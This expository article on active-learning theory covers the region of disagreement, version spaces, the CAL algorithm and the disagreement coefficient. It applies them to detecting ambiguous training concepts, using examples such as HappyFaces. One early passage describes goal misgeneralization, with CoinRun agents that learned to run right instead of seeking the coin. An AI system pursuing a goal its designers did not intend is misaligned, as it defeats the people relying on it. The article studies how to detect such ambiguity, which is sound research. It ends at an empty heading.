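# The Region of Disagreement, the Disagreement Coefficient and the Detection of Ambiguous Concepts

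## Training labels and the hypotheses that fit them

The region of disagreement and the disagreement coefficient come from the theory of active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which classifiers that all fit the training labels still differ. The disagreement coefficient relates the probability of such an input to how far the classifiers are from the correct one. Theorists use the two mainly to work out how many labels a learner needs. They also matter for AI safety, because training labels can leave the intended concept ambiguous, and a system may then learn the wrong concept without anyone noticing.

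*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, also show the thin drain that doctors insert into the chest to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to look for drains. It then does well on the dataset but less well on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters. The paper also uses an invented case in which every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background both label every training image correctly, but they disagree on an image of a cow in a desert.

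*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) connects such cases with goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns a goal in training that its designers did not intend. In a well-known example from the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so agents would earn the same rewards whether their goal was to reach the coin or to reach the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

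### Inputs, labels and the target

An input is whatever the classifier receives, such as an image, and its label is either 1 or 0. A hypothesis is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, seen or unseen. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of hypotheses that the learner may consider, such as all straight lines through a plane or all the functions that a particular neural network can compute under some setting of its weights. The target, h\*, is the hypothesis that gives the correct labels, meaning the ones that the labellers intend.

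Training inputs come from a training distribution, P, and the inputs the classifier receives after training come from a deployment distribution, Q. In the radiology example, P contains many treated patients and Q contains untreated ones. Papers on distribution shift usually call P the source distribution and Q the target distribution, but this use of "target" is unrelated to the target h\*.

The simplest theory covers the realizable case, in which H contains the target h\* and every training label agrees with h\*. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) also calls a finite set of labelled examples realizable by a class if at least one hypothesis in the class gives all of its labels. This second condition is weaker, because even if H does not contain the target, another hypothesis in H may agree with the target on every training input. A perfect fit to the training data therefore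 does not prove that H contains the target.

### The version space

The version space, V, is the set of hypotheses in H that agree with every training label. The name comes from *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which introduced candidate elimination, a procedure that starts with all the rules the learner may consider and removes those that conflict with each new example. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. *Generalization as Search* (Mitchell, 1982) developed the framework further and showed that when rules can be ordered by generality, a program need not list the whole version space. It can keep only the most specific and the most general rules that still fit, because all the other rules that fit lie between them.

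In the realizable case, candidate elimination never removes the target h\*, so V always contains it. V usually contains many other hypotheses too. For example, if H consists of straight lines in a plane, infinitely many of them will typically separate a finite set of points labeled 1 from a finite set labeled 0.

How good these other survivors are depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. In the class of thresholds on a line, each hypothesis gives 0 to every point left of some cut and 1 to every point from the cut onwards. This class can give a single point either label, but with two points it cannot give 1 to the left one and 0 to the right one, so its VC dimension is 1. Straight lines in the plane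 can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. As Hanneke recounts, the VC dimension determines which classes of two-valued functions a program can learn from random examples.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the result that matters most here, which Vapnik published in 1982. Suppose the case is realizable and the learner has n labels for inputs that it drew at random from P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in V has an error under P of at most the order of

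(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n.

The bound holds for all the hypotheses in V at once, so it applies to whichever one the learner chooses. With enough labels, every hypothesis in V is nearly always right on inputs from P.

Lee and colleagues use the ε-optimal set, which is closely related to the version space and contains every hypothesis whose risk under P is at most ε. If risk means the probability of a wrong label, Vapnik's theorem puts the version space inside the ε-optimal set, with high probability, for an ε that shrinks as n grows. Any two hypotheses in the ε-optimal set differ on at most a 2ε fraction of inputs from P. When ε is small, a held-out test set from P is therefore almost no use for choosing between them, which is why ordinary validation passes both the animal classifier and the background classifier. The theorem gives no guarantee about Q, and two hypotheses that agree on every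 input from P can still differ on most inputs after deployment.

### Four rules for the HappyFaces images

The company Aligned AI built a small benchmark, HappyFaces, around this difficulty. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every other face the word SAD. The unlabelled images contain all four combinations. A method must use both sets to produce two classifiers, one that goes by the expression and one that goes by the word, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows. Aligned AI calls images in which the face and word conflict "cross type", and calls their share of a dataset its mix rate. The first of the benchmark's two scores is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of test images right. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%.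 A method does better on both scores if it needs fewer conflicting images.

Daniels and colleagues call several concepts completely correlated when they agree on every input that P can produce but each pair of them disagrees with some probability under Q. They describe the intended concept in that situation as "fundamentally underspecified".

One can work the example out by hand after reducing each image to two bits: whether the face smiles, and whether the word is HAPPY. There are four kinds of image and so sixteen possible rules, since a rule may give each kind a 1 or a 0. The training labels fix two of those four entries. A smiling face with HAPPY gets 1, and an unsmiling face with SAD gets 0. The other two entries are free, which leaves four rules:

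| Image | Expression | Caption | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smiling, SAD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not smiling, SAD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expression rule depends only on the face, and the caption rule only on the word. AND requires both signs of happiness, and OR requires at least one. In Mitchell's terms, AND is the most specific rule that fits and OR is the most general. Two labelled images, one of each kind, are enough to narrow the sixteen rules to these four, and no number of further images from P would eliminate another.

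In threshold learning, several hypotheses also fit the labels, because the cut could lie anywhere between the rightmost 0 and the leftmost 1. But as long as that gap has any probability under P, more sampling will produce points in it, and each new label there narrows the gap. By contrast, more samples from P would not settle which HappyFaces rule is correct, because P contains none of the images that would distinguish the rules.

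A neural network receives pixels, and far more than four functions of those pixels fit the labels. For example, a rule that looked for the letter Y would fit them, since HAPPY contains a Y and SAD does not. To avoid counting such near-duplicates separately, Lee and colleagues treat two hypotheses as equivalent if they agree on every image in a given set of unlabelled deployment images. The letter rule and the caption rule then count as one hypothesis, as long as the only words in those images are HAPPY and SAD.

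### What the choice of class already settles

V contains all four surviving rules only if H does. If H contains only the expression rule and the caption rule, V has two members. Each gives opposite labels to the two kinds of cross-type image, so one label for a smiling face with SAD also determines the label of an unsmiling face with HAPPY. When H contains all sixteen rules, the two labels are independent and the learner needs both. The smaller class has VC dimension 1 and the larger class has VC dimension 4, if each kind of image counts as a single input.

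The smaller class achieves this economy by assuming that the intended rule is either the expression rule or the caption rule. If someone wanted the classifier to report happiness only when face and word agree, the intended rule would be the AND rule. A learner confined to those two rules could never find the AND rule, though it would still fit the training labels perfectly.

A textbook section on version spaces, *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, calls this kind of restriction a language bias. Candidate elimination adds no bias itself, but the choice of H can be enough to predict the label of an input unlike any of the examples. The section uses the example of a class of conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions to hold together. For HappyFaces, that class would exclude OR and keep the other three surviving hypotheses. A label of 1 for a smiling face with SAD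 would then leave only the expression rule, while a label of 0 would leave the caption rule and AND.

The same section contrasts language bias with preference bias. A decision tree can represent any Boolean function, so the class excludes none of them, but the learning algorithm prefers small trees. On HappyFaces it would choose expression or caption, which need one question, over AND and OR, which need two. That preference doesn't change the version space, only which member of it the learner returns. Neural networks have similar preferences. Lee and colleagues note that standard training tends to find the solution that relies on the most salient features, and that training several networks does not fix this, because each is biased towards the same simple functions. The lettering in HappyFaces is more prominent than the expression, so a typical network may well learn to classify by caption.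 Its output would not show that classifying by expression fits the labels just as well, which is the reason for studying the whole version space.

### Choosing which inputs to label

The theory that studies this set most closely grew out of a practical problem, which is that unlabelled data are often much easier to get than labels. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) gives the example of sorting web pages into news and other pages. A crawler can gather millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read each one to label it. In passive learning, the person labels a random selection. In active learning, the program requests labels from the unlabelled pool one at a time, using the labels it has received so far to choose the next request. Its label complexity is the number of labels it must request to reach a given error.

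Thresholds show how much active learning can reduce the number of labels needed, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses them as its standard example. To reach error ε, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, because it has to wait for random points to fall close to the cut. An active learner can ask about the middle of the remaining gap, discard half of it, and repeat, so about log₂(1/ε) labels suffice. For an error of one in a thousand, that means roughly ten labels instead of about a thousand. Not every class allows such a reduction, and the disagreement coefficient helps explain which ones do.

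In Hanneke's setting, the pool comes from the same source as the inputs the classifier will later have to classify. That assumption fails for HappyFaces. An active learner whose pool came from P would never see a smiling face with the word SAD, however well it chose its queries, so it needs inputs from Q.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Concept ambiguity occurs when hypotheses that fit the training labels assign different labels to the same deployment inputs. Novelty is how much an input differs from the training inputs, regardless of how the hypotheses label it.

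Novelty and disagreement often occur together and are easy to confuse. A smiling face with SAD is a new combination, and the surviving rules also disagree about it. But a smiling face with HAPPY in a typeface that never appeared in training is also new, and all four rules label it 1. Conversely, a point in the gap between two labelled neighbours on a line may be very close to both, and so hardly novel, yet the surviving thresholds still disagree about it. Daniels and colleagues encounter this distinction when they consider using novelty detectors to estimate a mix rate, because such a detector would have to avoid flagging images from a new domain on which the concepts still agree.

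Deployment inputs normally arrive without labels, so they are not enough to identify which of the surviving hypotheses is the target. To identify it, someone has to label at least one cross-type image or bring in knowledge from elsewhere. Unlabelled inputs might still be enough to detect that the training labels left the concept ambiguous. The remaining questions are when this is possible and how many inputs it takes.

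## The region of disagreement

In HappyFaces, the region of disagreement consists of the cross-type images. For thresholds, it is the gap between the rightmost 0 and the leftmost 1. For any version space V, the formal definition is:

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}.

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner called the region of disagreement the region of uncertainty in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994). The hypothesis class and the training labels determine which inputs belong to the region, and a distribution determines only how often those inputs occur. The same region can therefore have probability zero under P and a large probability under Q, as it does in HappyFaces.

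### Basic properties

The region never grows as labels arrive. A new label can only remove hypotheses from V, and any two hypotheses that disagree about an input after the removal were both in V before it. If the labeled input x is outside the region, every hypothesis in V already gives x the same label, so in the realizable case V does not change. If x is inside, the label removes at least one hypothesis, and x leaves the region because all the remaining hypotheses agree on it.

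In the realizable case, V contains the target h\*. All hypotheses in V agree on every input outside the region, so they all match h\* there and are correct. A surviving hypothesis can therefore err only inside the region, and Cohn and colleagues conclude that its error rate is at most the region's probability. They state this for the training distribution, but the argument applies to each input separately, so it holds for any distribution. Under Q, a surviving hypothesis has an error of at most q, the deployment mass of the region. Vapnik's theorem gives no such guarantee about Q.

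The proof requires h\* to be in H. Suppose H contained only the caption rule and the OR rule, while the labellers meant the expression. Both rules give 1 to an unsmiling face captioned HAPPY, so the image would lie outside the region of disagreement even though both rules would be wrong about it. A later section covers concepts missing from H.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that may decline to answer. They asked how often a classifier can answer if it must never make a mistake, whatever the distribution and whichever hypothesis in H is the target. One safe strategy is to answer only outside the region, and they proved that no other safe strategy answers more often. If a strategy labels an input x inside the region, at least one hypothesis in V gives x the opposite label, and that hypothesis could be the target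 because it fits all the training data. They then constructed a distribution that puts a small probability on x and spreads the rest over the training inputs. This distribution can produce the same training set, and when it does, the strategy sometimes gets x wrong. A learner that knows only H and the training labels can therefore be certain of an input's label exactly when the input lies outside the region.

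### Testing an input by fitting twice

V is usually far too large to list, but we can test whether a single input x lies in DIS(V) without listing V. We add x to the training data with the label 0 and look for a hypothesis in H that fits all the data, then repeat the search with the label 1. V consists of the hypotheses in H that fit the original training data, so both searches succeed exactly when two members of V disagree about x, that is, when x lies in DIS(V).

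If only one fit succeeds, every hypothesis in V gives x the label used in that fit. If neither succeeds, no hypothesis in H fits the original training labels, since any that did would give x one label or the other. In practice, a classifier that already fits the training data gives x one of the two labels, so only the opposite label needs a new training run.

In HappyFaces with all sixteen rules, a smiling face with SAD can be fit with either label, because OR gives it a 1 and AND gives it a 0. A smiling face with HAPPY cannot be fit with label 0, because an image of that kind is already labeled 1.

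Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, presents the double fit as a way to track V without storing it. El-Yaniv and Wiener use it for linear classifiers, where each fit checks whether a flat boundary can separate the 1s from the 0s, and fast methods exist for that. If the fitting procedure fails to find a hypothesis that fits when one exists, the test will report an ambiguous input as settled. This is a minor problem for linear classifiers but a serious one for neural networks.

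### The CAL algorithm

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner turned the region into a rule for requesting labels, which later authors named CAL after their initials. The algorithm starts with V equal to H and takes unlabelled inputs one at a time:

1. Take the next input, x, and check whether it lies in DIS(V).
2. If it does, request its label and remove every hypothesis that gives x the other label.
3. If it does not, record the label that all of V gives to x, without making a request.
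4. When the inputs run out, return any hypothesis left in V.

The table below shows a run of CAL on thresholds. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the target labels a point 1 if it is at least 0.62, a cutoff the learner doesn't know. Before the learner sees any labels, the region of disagreement is the whole interval except the point 1, which every threshold labels 1.

| Input | In the region? | Label | How CAL gets it | Region afterwards |
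|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | Yes | 0 | Request | 0.41 to 1 |
| 0.87 | Yes | 1 | Request | 0.41 to 0.87 |
| 0.23 | No | 0 | Inference | 0.41 to 0.87 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 1 | Request | 0.41 to 0.70 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 0 | Request | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| 0.93 | No | 1 | Inference | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| 0.64 | Yes | 1 | Request | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| 0.30 | No | 0 | Inference | 0.55 to 0.64 |

The third input, 0.23, can be labeled 0, since any cut between 0.41 and 0.87 fits. Labeling it 1 would require a cut at or below 0.23, but then 0.41 would also get a 1, which contradicts its label. Only 0 fits, so CAL records a 0 and moves to the next input.

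CAL requests labels for five of the eight inputs. A passive learner that requested all eight labels would end up with the same version space, because the three extra labels would not have ruled out any more hypotheses. The final region of disagreement is 0.09 wide, so if the inputs are uniform, the next one has a 9% chance of needing a label.

A learner that kept only the labels it requested would build up a training set concentrated around the boundary. Dasgupta explains that giving every input a label, whether requested or inferred, keeps the training inputs representative of their source. *Binary Classification* (Jamieson, Cano and colleagues, 2018) also includes the inferred labels in its algorithm.

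CAL considers inputs in the order they arrive and requests the label of each one unless it can already deduce it. It doesn't look for the most useful input to label, whereas binary search would have chosen the middle of the gap each time. Dasgupta calls such learners "mellow", and Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, describe the approach as conservative. How many labels CAL saves depends on how fast the region's probability falls, which the disagreement coefficient measures.

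### Novelty

Suppose inputs can be any real number, and an input of 500 arrives after the eight in the table. The surviving thresholds all cut between 0.55 and 0.64, so they all label it 1. Any detector based on distance would flag it, because it is hundreds of units from anything in the training data.

Now let H also contain intervals, which label points between two cuts 1 and all others 0. The interval from 0.6 to 1 fits all eight labels and labels 500 as 0, so 500 is now in the region. It is as novel as before, because neither the input nor the training data has changed. Whether it counts as ambiguous depends on whether the intended concept might have been an interval, and we can't tell that from the eight labels.

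Mixed HappyFaces images pose the opposite difficulty, because their parts are familiar. Smiling faces appear throughout the training images, and so does the word SAD. A detector that checked the expression and the word separately would not flag a smiling face with the word SAD, though the surviving rules disagree about it. A detector that flagged new combinations would catch this image but also harmless ones.

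### The confidence of a single classifier

Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, which the user converts to a label by cutting at 0.5. Cohn and colleagues considered treating a neural network's outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. They objected that this measures the uncertainty of one trained network and ignores how that network differs from all the others that would fit the same data. The usual training method worsens the problem because it tends to draw sharp boundaries even through areas where the network has seen no examples.

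"Improving Generalization with Active Learning" (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) uses a concept made of two separate triangles to show how querying only where a single trained network is uncertain can go wrong. In one run, the initial random sample contained no positive examples from the right-hand triangle. The network was uncertain only on the left, so all its queries went there, and after ten rounds it still missed the right-hand triangle. Over repeated runs, this way of choosing queries performed much more erratically than either random sampling or the paper's own method, which compares two networks.

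In Dasgupta's example with thresholds, 90% of the data lies in two groups at the ends of a line, and the rest lies in two small groups between them. A first sample will probably come entirely from the end groups. A learner that fits one threshold and then repeatedly queries the points nearest to it can settle on a threshold in the wrong small group and never query the other. Its error then stays at 5% however many more labels it gets, although another threshold has an error of 2.5%. After the first sample, the version space still contains every threshold between the two end groups, so a learner that queries points in the region of disagreement would query both small groups.

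A classifier can also be unsure about an input whose label is determined by the training data. For example, if its score rises gradually around 0.63, it might give the input 0.65 a score of only 0.55, even though every threshold that fits the table labels 0.65 as 1. Users of linear classifiers often reject inputs close to the boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved this method's trade-off between errors and unanswered inputs by letting it reject only inputs in the region of disagreement. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv later built a rejection method that approximates disagreement. It consistently outperformed rejection by distance from the boundary in their experiments.

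In detecting ambiguous concepts, the more dangerous failure is for a model to be confident about inputs inside the region of disagreement. For example, a network that has learned to classify by caption may label a smiling face 0 with near certainty if the caption SAD is clearly printed.

### Comparing two hypotheses

If two trained classifiers both fit the training labels, any input on which they differ is in the region of disagreement. But the region contains every input on which any pair of classifiers in V differs, so one pair may reveal only part of it. In HappyFaces, the expression rule and the AND rule differ on smiling faces with SAD but agree on unsmiling faces with HAPPY. The AND and OR rules differ on both kinds of face.

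Cohn and colleagues therefore trained one network to output 1 on as few inputs as it could while still fitting the labels, and the other to output 1 on as many as it could. For thresholds, this pair reveals the whole region of disagreement. In the example above, the two cuts would be at 0.64 and just above 0.55. For other classes, even a well-chosen pair may reveal very little of the region.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and 1,000 hypotheses, each of which labels a different input 1 and all others 0. Before any labels arrive, every input is in the region of disagreement, because one hypothesis labels it 1 and the others label it 0. Yet any two hypotheses differ on exactly two inputs, or 0.2% of the total. Two hypotheses compared on 100 random inputs would have about an 82% chance of agreeing on all of them.

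In this class, each label of 0 removes only one hypothesis from V and one input from the region. El-Yaniv and Wiener use such a class to show how slowly the region of a finite class can shrink. Hanneke describes an infinite version, in which each hypothesis gives 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. If every label so far is 0, then for any unlabelled point, the hypothesis whose rectangle contains only that point fits the data. So if no single point has positive probability, the region keeps probability 1 however many 0s arrive.

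The region of disagreement can therefore include every input even when any two hypotheses disagree on very few. In the class of 1,000, a learner could pick any hypothesis and be wrong on at most two inputs. An input is in the region if at least one surviving hypothesis labels it differently from another, but membership doesn't show how many hypotheses do so or how many other inputs they disagree on.

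### Classes that can fit any labels

Now suppose that H can give any labels to any finite set of inputs. Then for every input outside the training set, some hypothesis in H fits the training data and labels the input 0, while another fits the data and labels it 1. The region of disagreement therefore consists of all the unlabeled inputs.

This makes the region useless as a detector of ambiguous concepts. It would catch every ambiguous input only by flagging every new input, including ordinary images from P on which all sensible readings of the labels agree. More training data wouldn't help, since each label removes only its own input from the region. If inputs never repeat exactly, CAL requests every label, and the deployment mass q is 1 whether the labels leave the concept ambiguous or make it clear.

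Cohn and colleagues warned that for a network with many hidden units, the region of disagreement can cover the whole domain until the network has learned the concept well. Today's large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. If H contains every function such a network can compute, almost every new image is ambiguous under the literal definition.

The sixteen HappyFaces rules can also give any labels to the four kinds of image, but there the region was informative, since it contained only the cross-type images. This was possible because the two-bit description forces all images of one kind to share a label. Arbitrary functions of pixels have no such constraint, so the label of one photograph of a smiling face with HAPPY doesn't determine the label of the next, and a new one falls in the region with every other unlabelled input. The region was useful in HappyFaces because the person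 who wrote the description decided, before any training began, which images must receive the same label.

Zhang (2017), in *Active Learning in the PAC Setting*, considers querying everything in the region too conservative and describes an alternative that tolerates a few mistakes. A predictor may answer "don't know", but must keep its average error within some tolerance whichever hypothesis in V is the target. This works well for the 1,000 hypotheses that each give a single 1. Every input is in the region, but a predictor that always answers 0 is wrong on only one input in 1,000, so with a tolerance of 0.1% it never needs to say "don't know".

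This approach does not work for a class that can fit any labels, because whatever the predictor answers on a set of new inputs, some hypothesis in V gives the opposite label on every one. With a tolerance of 1%, the predictor can therefore answer at most 1% of the new inputs, or 2% if it picks labels by coin toss. The region of disagreement has probability close to 1 in both examples, but two surviving hypotheses differ on at most 0.2% of inputs in the first and can differ on every new input in the second. Getting a usable detector from a very flexible network requires restricting which of its functions count as hypotheses.

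## The disagreement coefficient

In the class of 1,000 rules that each label a single input 1, any two rules differ on only 0.2% of inputs, yet the region of disagreement contains every input. For thresholds, the region is the gap between the outermost surviving cuts, so it is small if every surviving cut is close to the target. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how large the region is relative to how much the rules differ from the target. It comes from Hanneke's *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* (2007), which analysed a relative of CAL that tolerates wrong labels.

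### Definition

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they label a random input differently:

dist(h, h′) = P(h(x) ≠ h′(x)).

The ball of radius r around the target, B(h\*, r), contains every hypothesis in H whose distance from h\* is at most r. In the realizable case, a hypothesis's distance from h\* is also its error, so the ball of radius 0.01 contains the hypotheses that are right at least 99% of the time.

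The hypotheses in the ball have their own region of disagreement, DIS(B(h\*, r)). The disagreement coefficient divides the probability of that region by r and takes the largest ratio over all radii above a floor, r₀:

θ(r₀) = sup over r > r₀ of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r.

Here "sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. The floor r₀ excludes radii too small to matter, so it can be set to ε when an error of ε is acceptable. When the floor is zero, the coefficient is usually written θ. Since no region has a probability above 1, θ(ε) is at most 1/ε.

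Alexander studied a closely related ratio, the capacity function, for passive learning in the 1980s, as Hanneke notes in *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011).

It is easy to read θ as the size of the region of disagreement. In fact it limits how large the region can be, given how far the surviving hypotheses are from the target. If every hypothesis in V is within r of h\*, then V lies inside the ball of radius r, and so

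P(DIS(V)) ≤ θ · r.

Suppose every surviving hypothesis has an error of at most 1%. The region then contains at most 2% of inputs if θ is 2, and at most half of them if θ is 50. If θ is 100 or more, the inequality does not limit the region's size.

The class of 1,000 rules shows that θ can be large even when the region of disagreement is empty. Every rule other than the target is at a distance of 0.002 from it, so the ball of radius 0.002 contains the whole class. The ball's region of disagreement has probability 1, which gives a ratio of 1/0.002 = 500. Smaller balls contain only the target and larger ones give smaller ratios, so θ is 500. If the learner's first label is a 1, only one rule survives and the region is empty, but θ is still 500 because it depends on the class, the target and the distribution, not on the labels so far. For thresholds, θ is only 2, although the region is nearly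 the whole line at the start of training.

### Thresholds and intervals

To calculate θ for thresholds, let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the target cut at z. A threshold that cuts at z′ differs from the target only on the inputs between z and z′, so its distance from the target is |z − z′|. The ball of radius r therefore contains the cuts from z − r to z + r. Two of these cuts disagree about an input exactly when it lies between them, so the region of disagreement also runs from z − r to z + r. Its probability is 2r, and dividing by r gives a ratio of 2. If the interval extends past 0 or 1, the region is shorter and the ratio is smaller, so the largest ratio, θ, is 2.

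This value hardly depends on the distribution being uniform. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, prove that θ is at most 2 for thresholds under any distribution. They measure how far a cut can move by the probability it passes over instead of by length, and the cut can still move in only two directions.

For intervals, the target labels inputs 1 between a and b and 0 elsewhere. Call its width w = b − a. There are two cases:

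- **When r is less than w,** every interval in the ball overlaps the target, because an interval that missed it would mislabel all of the target's 1s. Each end of the interval can move by at most r in either direction. The region therefore consists of a stretch of length 2r around a and another around b, which makes at most 4r in total and a ratio of at most 4.
- **When r is greater than w,** the ball also contains very short intervals anywhere on the line. Such an interval mislabels the target's 1s, which have probability w, and almost nothing else. Every input lies in one of these short intervals, so the region is the whole line and the ratio is 1/r.

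The second ratio is largest when r is just above w, so θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w. For w = 0.1, the ratio is 4 at small radii, falls to 3 as r approaches 0.1, and then jumps to 10. A target of width 0.5 has a θ of 4, while one of width 0.01 has a θ of 100. The hypothesis class and the distribution are the same in both cases, so a learner given them but not the target cannot determine θ.

If the target labels a single point 1, its width is zero and the short intervals are in the ball at every radius, so θ(ε) is 1/ε, the largest possible value. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes the effect on CAL. As with the class of rectangles, CAL has to request every label until an input is labelled 1. For a target of width w, this takes about 1/w inputs on average, and from then on the two ends behave like two thresholds. For a target of width zero, a 1 never appears, so CAL never stops requesting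 labels. Yet the surviving hypotheses are soon almost perfect, since each is an interval that fits between neighbouring 0s.

The same thing happens whenever the class has more capacity than the target requires. Hanneke considers unions of up to i intervals. If the target consists of i separate intervals, θ is at most the larger of 4i and one divided by the length of the shortest interval or gap. If the target has only i − 1 intervals, a hypothesis can include an extra interval anywhere, and θ(ε) is again 1/ε.

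*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) relates θ to the smallest number of labelled examples in a dataset that leave the same version space as the full set. For thresholds this number is two, since the rightmost 0 and the leftmost 1 are enough. For intervals it is at most four once the sample contains a 1, but if all the labels are 0, every example is needed. The paper proves that θ is at most the larger of 512 and 16 times a high-probability bound on this number, and also proves a bound in the other direction. The constants are too large to give a useful value of θ in an example like this one, but the result explains why θ is large when each label removes only a few hypotheses.

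### Linear separators on a sphere

Now let the inputs be uniform on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and let H contain every flat boundary through the centre. The VC dimension of this class is also d. We can picture the target's boundary as the equator.

Tilting the boundary by an angle φ, in radians, changes the labels in two wedges, which together make up φ/π of the surface. A separator within distance r of the target is therefore tilted by at most πr. Such a tilt can change an input's label only if the input is within an angle of πr of the equator, so the region of disagreement is a band around the equator. The ratio in the definition of θ is the band's share of the surface divided by r.

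On a circle, the band consists of two short arcs and the ratio is 2. On an ordinary sphere, the band's share is sin(πr), so the ratio approaches π as r shrinks. In higher dimensions, most of the surface is close to the equator. A point on the sphere has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. The point's height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates. The share of the surface in a band of fixed width therefore grows roughly with √d, as long as the band is thin.

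Hanneke gives the result as

(π/4)√d ≤ θ ≤ π√d.

For large d, approximating the height by a normal distribution gives θ ≈ 2.5√d, or about 25 in 100 dimensions and 250 in 10,000. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) extends the definition to losses other than the number of wrong labels, and again finds a bound proportional to √d for linear classifiers on the sphere.

Real inputs are never exactly uniform, but small departures from uniformity change θ only slightly. Hanneke shows that if a second distribution gives every set of inputs between λ and 1/λ times its original probability, θ changes by a factor of at most 1/λ². For example, if every probability stays between half and twice its original value, θ changes by a factor of at most four. The rule does not apply when inputs that had probability zero start to appear, as cross-type images do in HappyFaces.

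### How θ determines the number of labels

Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz analyse a version of CAL that requests labels in batches. They assume that H is finite and that all labels are correct. In each round, the learner waits until k inputs have fallen in the region of disagreement, requests their labels, and removes every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong. It stops when the region's probability is at most ε.

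Let Δ be the region's probability at the start of a round. The proof has three steps:

1. Consider a surviving hypothesis whose distance from the target is more than Δ/(2θ). It can be wrong only inside the region, so it is wrong on more than 1/(2θ) of the inputs there.
2. The probability that it gets all k labels right is less than (1 − 1/(2θ))^k, which is at most e^(−k/(2θ)). If k is large enough, every hypothesis this far from the target will probably make a mistake, and the learner will remove it.
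3. The remaining hypotheses are all within Δ/(2θ) of the target. By the definition of θ, the region of a ball with that radius has a probability of at most θ · Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2.

Each round therefore at least halves the region, which also halves the radius in the next round. After T = log₂(1/ε) rounds, rounded up, the region's probability is at most ε, and so is the error of every surviving hypothesis. For all the rounds to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to set k to 2θ ln(T|H|/δ), rounded up. The total number of labels is then about

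2θ · T · ln(T|H|/δ).

The table gives this total for a million hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure. The last column uses the standard bound for labelling random inputs, ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

| Error allowed | Batches, θ = 2 | Batches, θ = 100 | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 770 | 38,230 | about 16,800 |
| 0.000001 | 1,600 | 79,240 | about 16.8 million |

With θ = 2, the learner needs far fewer labels than it would with random inputs, and making the error a thousand times smaller only about doubles the number of labels. With θ = 100 and an error of 0.001, the bound is worse than the one for random inputs, although CAL itself never needs more labels than a passive learner. At an error of one in a million, the bound for θ = 100 is about 200 times smaller than the one for random inputs.

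In the batch version, the learner needs θ to choose the batch size k, but θ depends on the unknown target. CAL checks the region after every label, so it has no batch size to set.

For infinite classes with a finite VC dimension, Hanneke gives a bound for CAL of order θ(ε) · log²(1/ε), with a constant that depends on the class. If θ is finite, the number of labels grows no faster than log²(1/ε). If θ(ε) is 1/ε, the bound is no better than passive learning. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* notes that such bounds are often fairly tight, meaning that the algorithm needs nearly that many labels. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), bounds that used θ were the best general ones for active learning at the time.

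Hanneke also proves that CAL cannot avoid this dependence on θ. A hypothesis at distance r from the target misclassifies a random input with probability r, so it has a reasonable chance of being consistent with the labels of the first 1/r inputs. CAL has to request the label of any input on which a hypothesis it has not yet ruled out disagrees with the target. Among the first 1/r inputs, CAL requests at least P(DIS(B(h\*, r)))/(2r) labels on average, half the ratio in the definition of θ.

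*Activized Learning* avoids the worst cases by replacing the probability that hypotheses in the ball disagree about one random input with the probability that they can label k random inputs in every possible way. Dividing this probability by r and taking the supremum as before gives the order-k disagreement coefficient. For the target of width zero, the ball of radius r contains the intervals no longer than r. Such an interval can label two inputs 1 only if they are within r of each other, which happens with probability at most 2r. The order-2 coefficient is therefore at most 2, even though the ordinary θ is infinite.

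Hanneke builds an algorithm on this idea and proves that, for every class with finite VC dimension, some active learner needs a number of labels that grows more slowly than 1/ε. But the learner may be unable to confirm that it has succeeded, because verifying that a classifier is good can take far more labels than finding it. CAL both finds a good classifier and verifies it, since the probability of the region of disagreement bounds the classifier's error.

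### Bounds for other classes

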